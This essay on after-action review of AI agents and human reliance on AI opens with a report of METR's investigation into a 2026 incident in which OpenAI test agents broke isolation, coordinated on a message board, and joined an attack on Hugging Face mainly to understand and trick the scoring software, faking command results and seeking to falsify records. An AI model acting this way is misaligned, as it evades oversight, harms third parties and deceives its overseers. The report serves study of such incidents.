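In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reviews the agents' records. The reviewers were two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so the reviewers could not question it or run it again.

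OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is more likely to find agents that took part in the attack than agents that read the messages and did nothing. OpenAI later added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, which it found by searching for traces of the message board the agents had used. Together, the two sets contained about 1,300 different transcripts.

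To check how much the search had missed, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the collection captured a bit over 90 per cent of what the agents did there. Any facilitator who finds records by searching could make the same kind of check.

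Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. The reviewers had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and read a few excerpts themselves. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. METR did not notice it lying in the analysis but could not rule this out.

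### What the agents wrote about their reasons

The reviewers studied the motives of the 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining. AI readers tagged every reason that appeared in each agent's transcript.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about or reach the software that scored the test | 97 |
| Find solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
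| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program that the agent was meant to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The AI readers also picked a main reason for each agent: the scoring software for about 60 per cent, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. METR concludes that the attack seemed to be primarily about understanding the scorer in order to trick it, rather than about stealing answers.

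METR says its reviewers did not have time to inspect the tags in detail, and they believe the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. They are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary with the same title, gives the scorer as the most common reason but omits these cautions. Readers can check little of the evidence because OpenAI limited METR to publishing 30 excerpts of raw reasoning.

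The agents' written reasoning deserves some weight, because an agent has less cause to disguise its reasons if it expects no one to read them. Agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task. They also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions but did not seem interested in altering their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning text, but is not sure.

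But a reason that an agent states openly may still not be the real cause of its behaviour. Some agents wrote about helping their "peers" or the "collective". A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. If so, an agent's remarks about fairness to its peers would be partly a product of that training, and a reviewer could not tell how much by reading them. The scope that METR had agreed with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

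The conclusion is also limited because all 100 agents had joined the attack, so there was no comparison group. METR reports that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined quickly, so a few dozen did not. If those few dozen wrote about the scorer just as often, an interest in the scorer would not explain why the others joined. Agents that joined at the busiest hour may also have had different reasons from those that started the attack.

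Even the transcripts were not fully reliable, because agents had faked command results in at least 96 of them. The fakes METR saw were small tests and easy to spot, but a more sophisticated one would be harder to detect.

### METR's review beside AAR/AI

METR did not set out to follow AAR/AI, but its review covers much of the same ground.

| AAR/AI step | What METR did |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | Agreed seven questions and a range of dates with OpenAI |
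| 2. Explain the agent's objectives | Established which task and instructions the agents had received |
| 3. What should happen? | Compared the agents' behaviour with those instructions |
| 4. What happened? | Rebuilt a timeline from messages and transcripts |
| 5. Why did it happen? | Had AI readers tag the reasons in the transcripts |
| 6. What to learn from this decision | Drew lessons from groups of decisions, not from each in turn |
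| 7. What to learn overall | Published its conclusions, but did not assess OpenAI's planned fixes |

Step 3 differs the most. METR's reviewers knew how the incident had ended before they opened a transcript, so they were not protected from hindsight bias as Pat is by answering first. They could have stopped reading some transcripts at the point where an agent learned of the attack and predicted whether the agent would join. The answer varied, because at least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it.

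Close reading by people would have been far too slow for 1,300 transcripts, but it could work for a few dozen picked at random. The results would show how far to trust the AI readers' tags on the rest.

According to The Decoder, METR wants full investigations to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. Transcripts would not be enough, because the only direct way to learn what an agent would do in other circumstances is to run it in them.

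## From finding faults to deciding when to rely on the AI

METR's reviewers had to explain a past incident, whereas Pat, the test pilot, has to decide whether to let the airplane make the next landing. In their first study, Dodge and colleagues asked the students whether they would let the AI decide for them, but did not compare the answers with how well the AI decided.

To score the answers, the researchers would have had to know how both the student's choices and the agent's would have turned out. In Tug of War, they could perhaps have played on from the same position many times, using the agent's purchase in half the games and the student's in the other half. A student who refused to let the AI decide would have been right if the student's purchase won more often.

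Khanna and colleagues measured fault-finding instead. AAR/AI helped people find faults, but someone can find a fault without learning when to take over. A player who noticed that the StarCraft agent forecast rising base health just before a defeat would have found a real fault, but taking over at that point would probably have been too late. Other faults affect only decisions that the person would get wrong too, so taking over wouldn't help.

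### Which decisions to override

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 decisions. The person overseeing it would be right on 70 per cent of the decisions the AI gets right and 70 per cent of those it gets wrong. The table shows the expected results of four ways of using the AI.

| What the person does | AI decisions kept | Person's own decisions | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 right of 100 | None | 80 |
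| Overrides 15 of the 20 wrong decisions and 10 of the 80 right ones | 70 right of 75 | 17.5 right of 25 | 87.5 |
| Overrides 25 decisions at random | 60 right of 75 | 17.5 right of 25 | 77.5 |
| Decides everything alone | None | 70 right of 100 | 70 |

Two people who each override 25 of the AI's decisions accept its answer equally often, and they might give the same answers to a questionnaire about trust. But if one chooses the 25 well and the other chooses at random, the first does better than the AI alone and the second does worse. A review therefore helps if it shows people where the AI fails, and it can do harm if it only makes them trust the AI less.

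Overriding the AI on a group of decisions improves accuracy when the AI is right on them less often than the person would be, which here means less than 70 per cent of the time. The AI was right on 10 of the 25 well-chosen decisions (40 per cent) and on 80 per cent of those picked at random.

The example is optimistic in one respect, because people and AI systems often find the same cases hard. Suppose the person is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but only 40 per cent of the time on the decisions the AI gets wrong. The same 25 well-chosen overrides would then give about 84 right decisions and halve the gain.

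People who override an AI can end up rejecting more correct advice than wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from an AI that combines several kinds of data, the AI was right on 75 per cent of trials. Participants overrode it on 30.5 per cent, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They rejected 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the correct advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but not enough to make overriding worthwhile.

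Participants would have relied on the AI appropriately in 75 per cent of trials if they had accepted all of its advice. They did so in 61.8 per cent when they saw only the AI's overall advice, and in 66.9 per cent when they also saw explanations and separate advice from each kind of data. This improvement came from accepting the AI's advice more often in general. The extra information did not make participants better at telling good advice from bad.

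### Training people on an AI's successes and errors

A more direct approach, called onboarding, is to teach people where an AI succeeds and fails before they start using it. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried this in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, using a simulated AI that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

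Fifty crowd workers practised on nine questions. After answering each one, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, along with two contrasting questions and some typical words from that topic area. They then wrote down a lesson about when to trust the AI. This procedure resembles the inner loop of AAR/AI, except that the workers learned the right answer. In the test that followed, their written lessons stayed on the screen, and they could answer each of 15 questions themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer.

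Another 50 workers had no training but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Each worker's score, from 0 to 100, measured how closely the words of their final answers matched the correct ones. Trained workers averaged 58.2 and untrained workers 57.6, so training produced no clear overall gain. But the untrained workers had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers, which may have hidden a benefit of training.

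The average also combines workers who learned different things. Half of those with training worked out the right lessons and averaged 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. Some of the others drew lessons that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, when its actual strength was questions about musicians. Careful readers probably write better lessons and also answer more questions correctly, so the lessons may not explain the whole gap. Even workers with accurate lessons often did not follow them when deciding whether to hand over a question.

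Half of the workers missed the pattern, so the next study gave it to people in words. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents software that looks for groups of cases in which people rely on an AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group, for example as images of uncongested highways at night. In training, people try a case from a group and find out whether they and the AI were right. Then they read the group's description, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI on such cases, and figures for how well people and the AI do on them.

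The researchers tested this on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
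| Person with AI, no training | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after training | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI and on-screen recommendations, no training | 81.4 | 69.8 |

Training raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 points, a significant improvement (*p* = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). Trained people chose to use the AI's answer on 25.5 per cent of the images, compared with 16.5 per cent for people without training, so the improvement did not come from making people more suspicious of the AI.

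The evidence that the descriptions were responsible is weaker. Another group read no descriptions but practised with feedback on cases chosen by a different method, and scored 80.4 per cent. That was not significantly better than no training, but the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of training could also easily be due to chance. Practice with feedback may explain much of the benefit.

Training had no effect on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that this was because the AI was so much better than the participants, and because GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes admitted uncertainty. This fits the rule from the invented example, under which people who get about 53 per cent right on their own gain from overriding the AI only where it is right less often than that. There may have been few such questions.

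In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) went back to the exam questions to find out why the training had failed. They suspected that the measure was at fault, because someone who has learned that a language model is bad at statistics may still use its answer if they can't do the statistics either. So they asked people whether they would use the AI for a question, instead of asking them to answer it.

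Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, made this choice for 20 questions. They then studied descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses and made the choice again for the same questions. The descriptions came from the earlier study. Afterward, 18 of the 20 people were better at predicting when the model would fail. The average improvement was large (*d* = 0.88, *p* = 0.0009).

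The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the same questions twice. The results also varied greatly by subject. The table shows how often people correctly anticipated the model's performance in some subjects.

| Subject | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
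| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions named nearly all the subjects that improved. In the subjects that got worse, people seem to have applied descriptions that did not fit. An assessor could easily make the same mistake after a review. After finding that the airplane misjudges crosswinds, Pat might take over in all bad weather, including rain that the airplane handles well.

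One way to avoid this problem is to tell people how reliable the AI is on each kind of case as it comes up. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, recruited 272 people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice predictions, participants made 40 more and learned after each one whether they had been right. One group worked alone. The others received predictions from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time, and three of those groups were also told either its overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar people.

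All three kinds of information improved people's predictions compared with no information. Showing confidence, or accuracy for similar people, also helped participants judge when to trust the AI, and accuracy for similar people helped slightly more. The researchers made the task realistically difficult by ensuring the information was misleadingly reassuring for half of the AI's mistakes.

But the information stayed on the screen, so participants could use it without learning anything about the AI. The information was also hard to produce. To sort people into similar groups, the researchers trained a second program to predict when the AI would be wrong. On data with equal numbers of the AI's right and wrong predictions, where guessing would succeed half the time, the second program was only 66 per cent accurate. An assessor who reviews a few decisions may struggle to do better.

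In all of these studies, the researchers used a set of correct answers to work out where the AI failed. In AAR/AI, assessors have to work this out themselves, in domains that have no set of correct answers. The training studies are therefore better evidence about how people use a good lesson on the AI's failures than about whether a review will provide one.

### How people react to mistakes they have seen

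Reviewing an AI's mistakes could also lead people to reject it altogether. In the example above, someone who took over completely after seeing a single error would get 70 decisions right instead of 80. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which people abandoned fairly simple algorithms after even minor mistakes and judged them more harshly than human advisers. But in other studies, people preferred an algorithm to human judgement.

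Anthis and colleagues tested reactions to a newer kind of tool, which draws diagrams from written instructions. The 577 participants watched it attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which paid 50 cents if it drew the diagram correctly. Under the bidding rules, participants did best by bidding what they thought the chance was worth.

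The table's last column shows what someone should bid if they expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen and cared only about their average winnings.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that matches the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People bid significantly less after seeing more errors, but the bids fell by only 6 cents when the tool's record would have justified a fall of 20. They were cautious even after a single error, but this isn't clear evidence of aversion, because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could do it well. Every group saw at least one error, so the experiment can't show how much the first one lowered bids.

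The researchers had also expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complicated ones, but the average bids, 23 and 25 cents, did not differ significantly. These averages don't show whether people learned to bid less for the kind of diagram the tool had got wrong, as an assessor would need to.

People can also keep following an AI they know is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 students answer two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. For the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

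In the fifth conversation, GPT-4.5 always disagreed with the student. It persuaded 95 per cent of the students for whom it had always been right, 80 per cent of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61 per cent of those for whom it had been wrong all four times. There were only two possible answers, so a student in the last group who judged it by that record alone would have picked the opposite of whatever it recommended.

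Each student had been unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. Even so, many students followed the unhelpful version's advice despite having noticed its faults. Those who had used it rated the frequency of its errors at 5.6 out of 7 and its reliability at only 2.5.

Feedback made a large difference. People who learned the correct answers sided with a historically helpful model 67 per cent of the time and an unhelpful one 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, people sided with the helpful model 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent. Contrary to what algorithm aversion would predict, people started out trusting the model and lost trust only when they had evidence that it was wrong, and in another of the paper's experiments they trusted it more than they trusted human advisers (83 per cent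 compared with 65).

This is a concern for AAR/AI because Pat usually has no feedback either. GPT-4.5 argued for its decisions, which an airplane does not do, and people in these experiments had no structured way to check what they were told. A review might partly make up for missing feedback by exposing plainly impossible predictions. But if the agent's reasoning looks plausible, Pat may have no more reason to doubt it than the students without feedback had.

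### How long the lessons last

The training studies all tested people in the same session as the training. Stringham and colleagues' participants finished within 75 minutes, and Behzad and colleagues' typically took about 15. Pat might use the lessons from a review for months, so a gain that disappears within a week would be of little value.

Delayed tests exist for related kinds of training, and the results differ. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) describes training people to recognise AI-generated faces. When 342 of them took another test five months later, their accuracy had changed by between −7.3 and +6.4 percentage points, depending on the type of image and training, and none of the 20 comparisons showed a significant decline. These people had learned to see flaws in pictures, which may be easier to retain than rules about when to trust an agent.

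Training people to resist misinformation seems to wear off faster. According to *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), its effects faded within weeks or months in the studies that measured them. But it also cites studies in which school lessons or a podcast taught people rules for judging claims about medical treatments, and the benefit lasted at least a year. People may therefore remember a general rule, such as "check the forecast against the wind gauge", longer than they remember particular landings, though nobody seems to have compared the two for AI.

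It may also matter whether people work out an answer themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged whether information was true, with and without a chatbot, over four weeks. The chatbot corrected their mistakes during conversations, but their accuracy on new items without it fell steadily. This gives some support to AAR/AI's practice of having assessors write their own explanation before they see the agent's.

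*Verification Learning Theory* also draws on an older principle that learning carries over best when the later task requires the same kind of thinking as the practice. Pat reviews recordings that pause before each decision and has time to write, but in the air Pat would have to recognise a risky landing within seconds. A delayed test of AAR/AI should therefore measure when assessors take over from the agent while it is running, not just ask them to list its faults again.

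*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a way to test what people learn from checking claims with AI, suggests waiting 7 to 14 days and then testing them on new material, but adds that a test after one week doesn't establish that an effect lasts for months.

### When the model changes

A lesson can also become outdated even if the person remembers it. Mozannar and colleagues treated the AI as fixed in their 2021 experiment, and noted that people would have to revise their mental model whenever the AI changed. Developers now replace models often. For example, GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used, is no longer available.

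Stringham and colleagues show how much the lessons can change. They sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each required, and looked for skills on which at least a third of a model's answers were wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such weak spots, which accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, had one, which accounted for 11.2 per cent. Someone who had learned all five of GPT-3.5's weak spots would distrust GPT-4o on at least four skills where it no longer failed that often. Nearly 90 per cent of GPT-4o's errors fell outside its one weak spot, so there was also less of a pattern to teach.

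The invented example shows how an outdated lesson can do harm. The person who overrode 25 well-chosen decisions got 87.5 right, 7.5 more than the AI alone. Suppose an update corrects the 15 errors among those 25 decisions, so the AI is now right on 95 out of 100. If the person keeps overriding the same 25, they still get 87.5 right, which is now 7.5 fewer than if they accepted every decision.

An update that moves the errors to other decisions is worse. If the AI corrects those 15 decisions but starts getting 15 others wrong, it is still right on 80 out of 100, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the change. The person keeps overriding decisions that are now right and accepting ones that are now wrong, and gets only 72.5 right.

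Assessors should therefore record which version of the agent they reviewed, and treat their conclusions as provisional once a new version arrives. Pat could then review some crosswind landings to see whether the old fault remains, followed by a random sample of other decisions to look for new faults. If the agent's predictions are saved, software can also check them against every rule from earlier reviews, such as the rule that a base's health never rises. Researchers could test whether this works by training people on one version, switching half of them to another with the same overall accuracy, and measuring how many decisions it takes them to notice.
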